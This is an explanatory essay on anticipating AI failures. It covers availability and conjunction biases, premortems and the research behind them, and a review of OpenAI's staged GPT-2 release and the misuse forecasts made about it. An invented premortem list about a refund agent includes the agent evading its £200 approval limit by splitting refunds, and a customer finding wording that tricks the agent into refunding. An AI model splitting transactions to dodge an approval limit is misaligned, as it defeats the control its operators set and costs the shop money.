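# Calibrated imagination: how to anticipate AI failures without overweighting the vivid ones

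## Why vivid scenarios get too much weight

People anticipate AI failures by describing how an AI system or its users could cause harm, then judging how likely each of these failure scenarios is. Developers do this before they release a system, and governments do it before they write rules for one. The scenarios are mostly imagined, because many of the harms have rarely or never happened. A scenario's vividness is how easily, and in how much detail, someone can picture it. Vividness isn't evidence that a scenario is likely, but half a century of experiments suggests that people often treat it as if it were.

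The standard for such judgements is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about ten of them. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred lurid scenarios is poorly calibrated if only one comes true.

In one invented failure, an AI system that recommends drug doses at a hospital gives wrong doses for more than a hundred children during 2027 before anyone stops it.

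Here is the same failure with its history filled in. Late on a Friday in 2027, the supplier installs an update that makes the hospital's dosing system read children's weights in pounds as if they were kilograms. The one pharmacist who notices writes to the supplier and leaves for a week's holiday. Nobody opens her message, and the system gives wrong doses for more than a hundred children before anyone stops it.

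The second version is the less likely of the two, even though many readers will find it more plausible. Whenever the story comes true, the bare event happens too, but the bare event can also happen because of a corrupted patient database, an intruder, or a cause nobody has thought of. By the conjunction rule of probability theory, P(A and B) ≤ P(B) for any events A and B, whether or not they are related. Each detail in the story is another A, so adding it can't make the story more likely.

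### Judging by what comes to mind

People estimate how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones. But other factors also affect ease of recall, and they bias the estimate.

In one of their studies, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 of the 152 people chose first for most of the letters. For each letter, the median estimate was that it appears first twice as often as third. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter. In a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference. In another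 study, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 said the list had more names of the sex with the famous people.

Anyone can check the answers to those questions by counting, but the probability of a unique event can't be checked that way. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge such events by constructing stories that lead from the present to the event. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems nearly impossible, while a single compelling story can make it seem probable. This part of their paper was conjecture, but other psychologists soon tested how imagining an event affects people's judgment of its probability.

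Their main example was a clinician wondering whether a depressed patient who complains of being tired of life will attempt suicide. Past patients who attempted suicide are memorable, so the clinician may recall them, notice that nearly all were severely depressed, and conclude that this patient is in great danger, although only a minority of depressed patients attempt suicide. The clinician needs to know what share of all past patients who resembled this one attempted suicide.

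That share is a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in a defined set of past cases. If a commuter's train ran late on 30 of last year's 200 working mornings, the base rate of lateness is 15%. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and choosing it takes judgement. On a morning of heavy snow, the commuter would do better to look only at last winter's snowy mornings, when the train may have been late half the time. For a new kind of AI failure, reasonable people can disagree about which past cases belong in the class, and it is then easy to rely on a good story instead.

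Heavy news coverage of a risk doesn't necessarily lead people to overestimate it. The usual evidence that it does is *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), in which Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues had people estimate yearly deaths in the United States from 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes such as homicide and tornadoes and underestimate quiet ones such as diabetes, much as newspapers over- and under-report them. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data together with two later datasets, one German and one Swiss. Media coverage was skewed towards dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people's estimates were skewed that way only in the 1978 data. Across the three datasets combined, the evidence favoured no difference between people's estimates for dramatic and quiet causes.

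Pachur's further analyses suggest that people estimate deaths from what they know of their own friends and relatives, and give less weight to the news. This is reassuring about heart disease but may be less so about AI, since hardly anyone knows people who have been affected by a large AI failure. Whether news coverage distorts estimates of AI failures remains an open question, which the 1978 study does not settle.

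### How added detail makes a forecast feel likelier

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that vary only the detail in a description. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied what they called the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating "A and B" as more probable than B alone. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism. Most people ranked it more likely that she was now a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The longer description resembles Linda more, and people judge probability by resemblance.

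The same researchers then tested forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of several events in 1983, on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with the same death toll. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

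Forecasting experience did not prevent this error. That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983, and its average was 0.14%. A second group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Its average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though this outcome required an invasion as well as a suspension. The gap was smaller for another pair of questions, where the estimates were 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall along with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that a fall in consumption already brings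 high prices to mind, so naming them adds little.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, on the website GreaterWrong, argues that nothing prompted the first group of analysts to read "a suspension of relations" as one without an invasion, because each group saw only one of the two statements. It then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

However, the contradiction is between the two groups' averages, not within any one forecaster's answers, so it doesn't show which average is wrong. The students who read about the earthquake may have given too much weight to a vivid story, or those who read only about a flood may have forgotten that earthquakes can cause one, making 2.2% too low. These two explanations call for opposite corrections when forecasting AI failures.

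Tversky and Kahneman also pointed out that they had built their problems to produce the error, so its rate in their studies does not show how common it is in ordinary thinking. Nor does the effect always appear. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, records mixed results from a 2021 attempt, in which the researchers found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James.

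One explanation for why a cause is so persuasive is that people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be *given* the cause than how likely both are together. If Russia invaded Poland, a break in relations would be quite likely. That higher probability then raises people's estimate of both happening.

They also found that small changes in procedure reduced this error. In one problem, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot exceed the first, yet 65% of the students made it higher. When students also estimated the share of men over 55 before estimating the combination, the error rate fell to 31%. When the question asked for a number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, it fell to 25%. With both changes, it fell to 11%. The error was much harder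 to reduce in the Linda problem, so these changes can't be expected to work on every story. Still, the results suggest that it helps to write down the parts of a scenario before estimating the probability of the whole.

For a chain of steps, that means multiplying. The hospital story has five: the supplier installs the update, the update introduces the unit error, the only pharmacist to notice goes on holiday, nobody opens her message, and more than a hundred children get wrong doses before anyone intervenes. Suppose, generously, that each step has an 80% chance given that all the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of

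0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

A story can be more likely to be false than true even when each step is likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did, the whole story has about an 11% chance. When one step makes the next more likely, multiplying their separate probabilities as if they were unrelated gives too low an estimate.

Stories of AI harm often combine three steps so smoothly that they are hard to tell apart: capability, propensity or intent, and adoption. Capability is what a system can do, or enable a person to do, under given conditions. Propensity is how often an AI system does a harmful thing it is capable of. For human misusers, the corresponding step is intent. Nearly every home contains a kitchen knife, but very few people mean to stab anyone. Adoption is whether, how widely and how soon people put a capability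 to use. Video calls worked for years before most offices held their meetings on them. A striking demonstration is evidence about capability, but it can make the entire chain feel settled while providing almost no evidence about the other two steps.

### Harms that can come about in many ways

The 33% is the probability of one path. It is not the probability that the dosing system harms a hundred children, because that harm has other paths, and here the arithmetic turns round. Suppose there are twenty independent ways for it to happen within a year, each with a probability of only 5%. The chance that at least one of them occurs is

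1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Nobody looking at any one of the twenty would call it likely. (If the routes share a common cause, so that they tend to occur together, the total is lower.)

People seem to judge the probability of "A or B" about as badly as that of "A and B". In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates (1989) found that people very commonly judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of its two parts, which looks like averaging. Tversky and Kahneman argued that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more probable than an equally probable one that can arise in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. This applies to a safety case for an AI system, which is also a careful plan.

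Routes to failure that nobody has listed get even less weight. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied the diagrams engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, using the example of a car that will not start. They varied what the diagrams contained, and their main result was that people were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out. Splitting one branch into two also made its causes seem more important. When a branch is removed, people should move its probability to the branch marked "all other", but they don't move all of it. Russo and Kolzow confirmed this in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). They tested several explanations and identified availability as a broad threat to such estimates, since people mostly don't think of causes that are missing from the page. Ambiguity about which cause belongs to which branch added to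 the problem.

Past experience can also limit the possibilities people consider. Tversky and Kahneman cited the geographer Robert Kates, who in 1962 described people on flood plains as "prisoners of their experience". They didn't think it worth preparing for losses greater than those from the worst flood they had recently lived through.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and a second psychologist, Derek Koehler, offered a general account of these results. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Let H be the description in question and A the alternative, and let s stand for support, the strength of the evidence that a person can summon for each. Then

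judged P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Spelling out the ways an event could happen can make it seem more likely, which psychologists call unpacking. In an invented example, a hospital manager's support is 1 for "the dosing system will cause serious harm this year" and 9 for "it will not", so she judges the probability of harm to be 1/10, or 10%. A colleague then spells out the first description as harm from a unit error, a mixed-up patient record, an intruder, or any other cause. The event is the same, but the list reminds her of possibilities she had overlooked and makes others more prominent. Her support for harm rises to 3, and her probability to 3/12, or 25%. If the colleague had instead listed the ways staff might catch an error in time, raising her support for "it will not" to 19, her probability would have dropped to 1/20, or 5%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed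 both effects. Professionals are susceptible too. In *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, lawyers gave higher probabilities to possible trial results when the descriptions were more detailed.

Unpacking an event is easy to confuse with adding detail to it, as in the hospital story, because both raise people's probability estimates. Added detail narrows the event. "Harm through a unit error" is only one kind of "harm", so anyone who rates it as more likely than "harm" has made a mistake. Unpacking lists ways the event could happen without narrowing it. Since "harm through a unit error, an intruder or anything else" covers the same cases as "harm", people who give it a higher rating may be correcting for causes they had overlooked.

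Breaking failure into specific causes may also lead people to overestimate its likelihood. Tversky and Koehler found that when people judge more than two competing possibilities one at a time, the probabilities they give tend to add up to more than 100%. A risk team that lists fifteen mutually exclusive causes for the next serious failure and gives each of them 10% has assigned a total of 150%. Making the shares add up to 100%, including one for causes not on the list, removes the inconsistency but doesn't determine how large that last share should be. The team should also list specific ways things could go right, because a list of only failures will bias the estimate before anyone has looked at evidence.

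Forecasters of AI failure can therefore err by believing vivid scenarios or by missing ones they haven't imagined, and a crude correction for either error makes the other worse. Someone who discounts every elaborate scenario will stop collecting the unlikely routes that together make a harm likely. But someone who keeps collecting routes will produce many elaborate scenarios and come to believe some of them. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main tool for assessing probabilities. On that view, forecasters should use imagination to list possible failures and another method to estimate how likely they are.

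## The premortem and the experiments behind it

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, a group exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons while there is still time to change the plan. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein argued that projects often fail because people who know a plan's weaknesses are reluctant to speak up during planning.

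Once everyone knows the plan, the leader starts the exercise by announcing that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic. They then take turns reading out one reason that nobody has given yet, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan, but nobody ever says how likely each reason is.

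One of Klein's examples is a project to give military planners better algorithms for air campaigns. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In a premortem at another organisation, an executive noticed that the team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, which nobody had brought up in an earlier 90-minute meeting.

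Klein chose these success stories himself, but they show fairly clearly how a premortem can help. In both, someone in the room already had the important information, and the exercise made it easier to share. An hour's meeting can more plausibly help people do that than predict the future.

### A refund agent that has already failed

Suppose an online shop plans to let an AI support agent issue refunds of up to £200 without asking a person. The leader of the premortem says that it is now six months after the launch, and the shop has just switched the agent off in embarrassment. Ten minutes later, the group might have this list:

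- The payment company changed its software interface. Refund requests timed out, the agent sent them again, and some customers got their money twice.
- The marketing team extended the Christmas returns period, but nobody updated the policy document that the agent uses.
- The agent passed difficult cases to an inbox that nobody had the job of reading.
- Managers cut the support team before the launch because they expected savings, and too few of the remaining staff knew how to handle exceptions.
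- Refunds above £200 needed a person's approval, but the approvers were busy and clicked "yes" every time.
- A customer found a form of words that produced a refund without a return and posted it online, where thousands of people copied it.
- The agent got round its limit by splitting a large refund into several small ones.
- The director who had championed the project left, and her successor found that nobody had measured whether it saved money.

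Probably only the copied trick and the split refunds would interest a newspaper, and most of the other entries are ordinary problems of running software and managing people. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes timeouts, interface changes, unclear escalation paths and weak control over changes among the causes engineers should look for. The British civil servants who built an AI assistant called Assist make a similar case in Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025). Their invented examples include a manager who cuts staff on the assumption that AI will do the work, and a recruiter who accepts an AI tool's scores for job applicants because they sound plausible. McKinsey Quarterly has an anecdote about a real premortem on an advanced-analytics system in which participants came up with mainly organisational and cultural problems.

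A few specific questions can help a group that gets stuck on hackers and rogue machines. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*, an opinion article about AI agents, suggests asking what an agent can reach, and what it can change rather than just read. The refund agent can change customers' bank balances, which soon leads the group to ask what happens if it pays someone twice.

The shop can act on much of this list without estimating any probabilities. Giving someone the job of reading the inbox takes little effort, so it hardly matters whether the chance of trouble is 2% or 20%. Probabilities matter when a fix takes a lot of money or work, when the team can't fix everything, or when the reasons together seem like enough reason not to launch.

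### What the experiments measured

Klein's article cites one piece of research, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington called *Back to the Future*. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein wrote that prospective hindsight, or imagining that an event has already occurred, increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but the study did not find this, because Mitchell and her colleagues didn't assess the quality of the reasons.

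A team that thinks of thirteen reasons instead of ten has three more to look into, but all three could be far-fetched. The researchers were more cautious about the benefits than Klein was, and FM magazine's *The premortem* quotes them as theorising that looking back on a future event "might improve decision making". Klein's version nevertheless appears in practical guides such as the Public Health Foundation's *Pre Mortem Analysis*.

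In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins compared premortems with other ways of criticising a plan. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu, under five conditions. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had already failed lowered students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Confidence also rose most in the premortem condition once the students had thought of solutions. But lower confidence is only an improvement if people were too confident before, and the experiment didn't test whether the plan would have worked.

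In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) ran a similar test with 53 students. The plan, a university's response to a possible security breach, gave everyone five days to change their email password. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. Imagining success made no reliable difference compared with the unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in groups made no detectable difference to confidence, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

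Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) report four much larger studies in *Problems with Premortems*, in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. But they were also more inclined to blame their imagined failures on bad luck, the weather and other things outside their control, and they did no more than the others to improve their results. They were thinking about their own performance, not a team's plan, so the effect may be different in a meeting. If the effect does carry over, the shop's staff would blame dishonest customers and the payment company and overlook their own unread inbox.

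The best evidence that premortems uncover real risks comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and they suggested better changes to the plan.

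The torpedo plan came from a historical case, so the panel could also check the teams' lists for "black swans", meaning hard-to-predict, potentially catastrophic problems that people had missed at the time. The premortem teams were better at finding these too. This is a more demanding test than counting reasons or measuring confidence, because it compares the lists with what happened.

It's still only one case, and 101 people in teams of that size make between 17 and 25 teams. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018), a dissertation on the same comparison, reports that the premortem was superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests it wasn't superior in all of them. Counting hits also favours teams that write longer lists. To estimate how likely an item on a premortem list is, someone would need to know how many listed items never happened, over many projects.

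There is also a little evidence about performance. In earlier work that Veinott supervised, 52 army cadets did six timed field exercises in teams, using a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method of checking plans for the rest. They committed fewer fouls with the premortem, and planning took no longer. It is less clear that announcing the failure is what helps. In one comparison from the same project, people who only considered the worst case came up with about as many reasons and solutions as those who did a premortem, though in a later comparison the premortem group came up with more reasons.

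### Imagining a failure makes it seem more likely

Losing confidence that a plan will work is the same as gaining confidence that it will fail. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that merely imagining an event can make people think it is more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, described an experiment from shortly before the 1976 American presidential election. Some people imagined Gerald Ford winning and others imagined Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group gave him, although nobody had learned anything new about the candidates. A second experiment, about a college football team's season, had a similar result.

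Derek Koehler reviewed studies of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and found the same pattern when people explained why something might be true. He argued that any task that requires people to treat a possibility as true for a while is enough to raise their confidence in it. They look for evidence that bears on that possibility, interpret what they find as if the possibility were true, and neglect the alternatives.

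A premortem is a task of this kind, since the leader states as fact that the plan has failed, and everyone then explains why. This may do little harm in Klein's setting, because people who have just drawn up a plan are often overconfident about it, and lowering their confidence probably brings them closer to the truth.

Some groups forecasting AI harm start out overconfident that things will go well, and a premortem should help them. But a group that already overrates a vivid scenario will probably overrate it more after spending an hour explaining how it came about. The experiments on confidence can't distinguish the two cases, because a drop in confidence looks the same whether it corrects a mistake or makes one worse.

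Psychologists have found that explaining a different outcome can reduce the effect, as long as people find the alternative easy to imagine. The shop's team could spend another ten minutes explaining why the refund agent was still working well after six months. This might not cancel the effect completely, since Keysor and colleagues found that imagining success changed their students' confidence little, but it would at least give the team some reasons to expect success.

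### Setting the probabilities separately

A premortem answers the question of why a plan failed, given that it did. To forecast a particular kind of failure, people also need the chance that the plan fails at all:

P(failure through a cause) = P(failure) × P(cause given failure).

Suppose the group thinks that, if the refund agent fails, there is a 40% chance that the unread inbox will be the main cause. By the end of the meeting, people may remember this as a 40% chance that the inbox will make the project fail. But if the shop has withdrawn three of its last twenty new software systems within six months of launch, a reasonable first estimate of the chance of failure is 15%. The chance that the agent will fail mainly because of the inbox is then 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06, or 6%.

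If the discussion has convinced everyone that the chance of failure is 50%, the same calculation gives 20%. Overestimating the overall chance of failure inflates the estimate for every item on the list in the same proportion. The premortem can't help them choose between 15% and 50%, because everyone has agreed to assume that failure is certain.

The list is therefore a set of candidate causes, and someone should estimate their probabilities in a separate step. It's probably best to wait a few days and give this step to people who were not in the room, because they have no imagined failure of their own to defend and can write down the overall chance of failure before reading any of the reasons. They can then divide that chance among the causes, keeping a share for causes that aren't on the list.

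This advice is an inference from Carroll and Koehler's work. None of the premortem experiments described here tested whether fresh judges or a delay would produce more accurate probabilities. Outsiders may also lack the knowledge that made the premortem useful, such as how slow the laptops in the field are. To help with this, the person who suggested a reason could add a sentence or two of evidence, without estimating a probability.

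Existing guides handle this step differently. The Public Health Foundation has the same team list the reasons and assign their probabilities. In its guide to running premortems, the Uncertainty Project suggests an optional small Delphi exercise after the list is complete, in which people typically make their estimates independently, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. This reduces the pressure to agree with the boss, but the people making the estimates have still just spent an hour imagining failure. The Cabinet Office's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, written for British government teams, at least separates the two jobs, with one set of questions for exposing risks and a record in which the team assesses them.

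Writing the reasons down can make people less willing to give them. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems on government strategy, worried that the results might leak to the press or Congress, and that some participants might use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. They held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. That may well have made people more candid, but it also means nobody can check which of the imagined failures happened. An anonymous list of reasons would preserve some of the candour and still allow a check.

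### Premortems on AI

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of a premortem on an AI system or an AI safety plan, though the term is in use. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (October 2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper discussed a new "pre-mortem" from Harvard's Belfer Center that he co-wrote. Its subject is an AI-assisted terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Casper said the researchers had picked "one of the more dramatic scenarios", hoping to help prevent it or to make the discussion afterwards better informed.

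This differs from Klein's exercise, in which a team examines its own plan and its members reveal doubts they had kept to themselves. The researchers started from a disaster and worked out how it might happen. That can be useful preparation even for an unlikely attack, because the damage would be so great. But they chose the scenario partly for its drama, so their detailed description isn't evidence that it's likely. In the interview, Casper said that the trends suggest "credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now", and also that it's hard to say that any particular event is a few months away. Two readers could agree with both statements while one puts the chance of such an attack by the end of 2027 at 5% and the other at 60%.

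AI companies hold exercises of their own. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies working through the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. An OpenAI spokesperson said the scenarios in the company's exercises "are not treated as inevitable". But according to the report, many leading AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, and many people in the industry expect one within six to twelve months.

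They may be right, and they may be holding the exercises because they already expected a disaster. Rehearsing one may also have made it seem more likely to them, as imagining a Carter victory did for the people in Carroll's experiment. The companies could find out how much the exercises change people's minds by asking each participant to estimate the probability of a disaster before and after the session.

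## GPT-2 in 2019: forecasting misuse before release

In February 2019, OpenAI published a list of ways people might misuse its newest AI system, GPT-2, and withheld most of the system because of those concerns. More than seven years later, we can compare the list with what people did.

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening in a matching style, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI acknowledged the model's faults in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). About half of the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. GPT-2 did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

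OpenAI listed four malicious uses, which it introduced with the words "We can also imagine": generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It didn't give dates or probabilities, or say how common any of these uses might become. A separate list of beneficial uses included writing assistants and translation.

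### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI had built GPT-2 in four sizes. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. In February the company released only the smallest, with about 120 million, and withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but it intended the delay to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give people in AI more time to discuss the consequences.

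The second size followed in May, the third in August and the full model in November. OpenAI said the gaps between releases gave people time to study each model and its effects before the next one came out. It also shared the larger models privately with outside researchers, who tested some of the fears.

In August OpenAI reported one of these tests, by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked some of the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign probably would, so the 72% reflects the work of a human and a model together.

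When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported the Cornell researchers' credibility scores for three of the sizes. People gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, the next size down 6.72, and the one below that 6.07. The small gap between the two largest models made OpenAI more willing to release the full one, since the slightly less convincing model had been public since August. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had meanwhile shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They made versions for white supremacism, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism.

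OpenAI also built a detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text. The company thought this was too low for the detector to work alone, and had said in August that a system in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector needs such high accuracy when machine-written text is rare. If 1% of a million posts are machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind, it catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people. About five out of six flagged posts are therefore written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and only 990 by people.

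OpenAI had "no strong evidence" of actual misuse. It had seen some people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It thought misuse would become more likely if such models became more reliable and coherent. It also acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat, and that determined people could build a similar model without its help.

That result is hard to interpret. The full model had not been public during the nine months, and the next largest had been public for about three. GPT-2 may not have been useful enough to misuse, OpenAI may have prevented misuse by withholding the best version, or misuse may have happened without anyone noticing. Acting on a forecast, as OpenAI did, can make the forecast harder to check.

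### The critics and the Photoshop comparison

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the decision. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the creator of the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called it an irresponsible publicity stunt that spread fear. Outsiders also couldn't fully verify OpenAI's results without the model. But according to a commentary from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, people who work on AI policy welcomed the attempt to set norms for publishing risky research, even if this model wasn't especially dangerous.

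Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, made a fuller case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones. Knowing about a nuclear weapon doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. He cited Photoshop as a precedent. When it came out, people worried that it could be severely abused. Thirty years later schoolchildren could use it, and society had come through fairly well because everyone knew that photographs could be faked. Stalin's doctored photographs had worked better because few people at the time knew this.

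Zhang used Photoshop as a base rate, but one case can't show how often societies adapt to a new means of deception, and the answer depends heavily on which case someone picks. Swindlers have used letters, telegrams, phone calls and emails, and people still fall for well-known scams. A forecaster who classed GPT-2 with these, as another cheap way to produce messages, would have expected fraudsters to adopt it eventually. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply on the same website, objected to the Photoshop comparison, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

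Zhang's comparison also addressed a different question from the one OpenAI had raised. People do use Photoshop to deceive each other, but the precedent suggests that the damage stays limited. That could be true even if all four of the uses OpenAI imagined came about.

Zhang also argued that none of the samples OpenAI had shown was good enough to misuse directly. He later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong page of raw samples, and that the right ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories.

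Critics also questioned whether OpenAI had the expertise to judge misuse. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a fast.ai post that argued for release, called for a team from several disciplines with a deep knowledge of the history of related fields. Withholding the model didn't stop others from building it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his own copy, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

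### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the question of whether people will misuse an AI system into three stages. Goldstein worked at CSET and Sastry at OpenAI.

The first stage is assessing plausibility, or whether the system can do the harmful thing at all. Researchers usually test this by red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries and try to make the system do it. One success is enough, and even a near miss may count, because later improvements could let the system succeed.

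The second stage, performance, is how well the system does the task. It includes reliability, cost, ease of use and uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the system than with the tools they would otherwise use. In one experiment at this stage, researchers sent AI-written and human-written letters to 7,132 American state legislators, whose offices answered the AI-written ones only slightly less often. That is good evidence that a campaign of fake letters from voters could work, but not that anyone is running one.

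In the third stage, observed use, researchers study what form misuse takes in the real world, who is responsible and how often it happens. The evidence comes from companies that monitor their users, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases. The first two stages mostly measure capability, and only the third shows whether anyone both intends to misuse a system and has a reason to adopt it.

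There was good evidence that misuse of GPT-2 was plausible. Its samples showed that it could write fake news, and the Middlebury researchers showed that it could write propaganda. But OpenAI had no experiment showing that it could be used for impersonation.

The evidence of performance was thinner and mostly came after the announcement. Readers in the Cornell study found GPT-2's text fairly convincing, but the study compared it with New York Times articles. A propagandist would compare it with a hired writer's work, and a spammer with the message he already sends to a million people. A credibility score also doesn't measure how many people would click on a link in a phishing email. Neither the Cornell figures nor the Middlebury demonstration measured how much GPT-2 would help the people OpenAI was worried about.

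There was no observed use of GPT-2, so the alarm in February rested on plausibility, and by November on plausibility and some evidence of performance. OpenAI could hardly have observed the misuse of a model it hadn't released. It did have some evidence of intent, because, as it pointed out in February, political groups were already running fake accounts and harassing people online. But people who want to flood a website with abuse may not need a language model to do it, or may not bother to learn to use one.

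Goldstein and Sastry warn of a mistake they call mirroring, in which analysts assume that adversaries will misuse a system the way the analysts would. In their example from the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. That didn't happen, but criminals did use encryption to hide their activities.

### Clark's verdict five years later

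Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, returned to it after moving to Anthropic, another AI company. In *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2024) wrote that everything the announcement had listed had happened, but mostly much later and with far better AI systems than GPT-2. He also thought the effects had so far been smaller than he and his colleagues expected. The most disruptive use of language models was probably the mass production of low-grade web pages to make money, which they hadn't listed and which doesn't require malice.

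Clark thought his team got the timing of misuse wrong partly because it had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology. Goldstein and Sastry describe this kind of mirroring, which mainly distorts estimates of adoption. Very few organisations have OpenAI's skills and money. Most people who might misuse a language model had to wait until companies put a simple interface on it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in late 2022. Clark's team was right that GPT-2's successors would be able to write spam, but it had imagined users who wouldn't mind awkward early tools.

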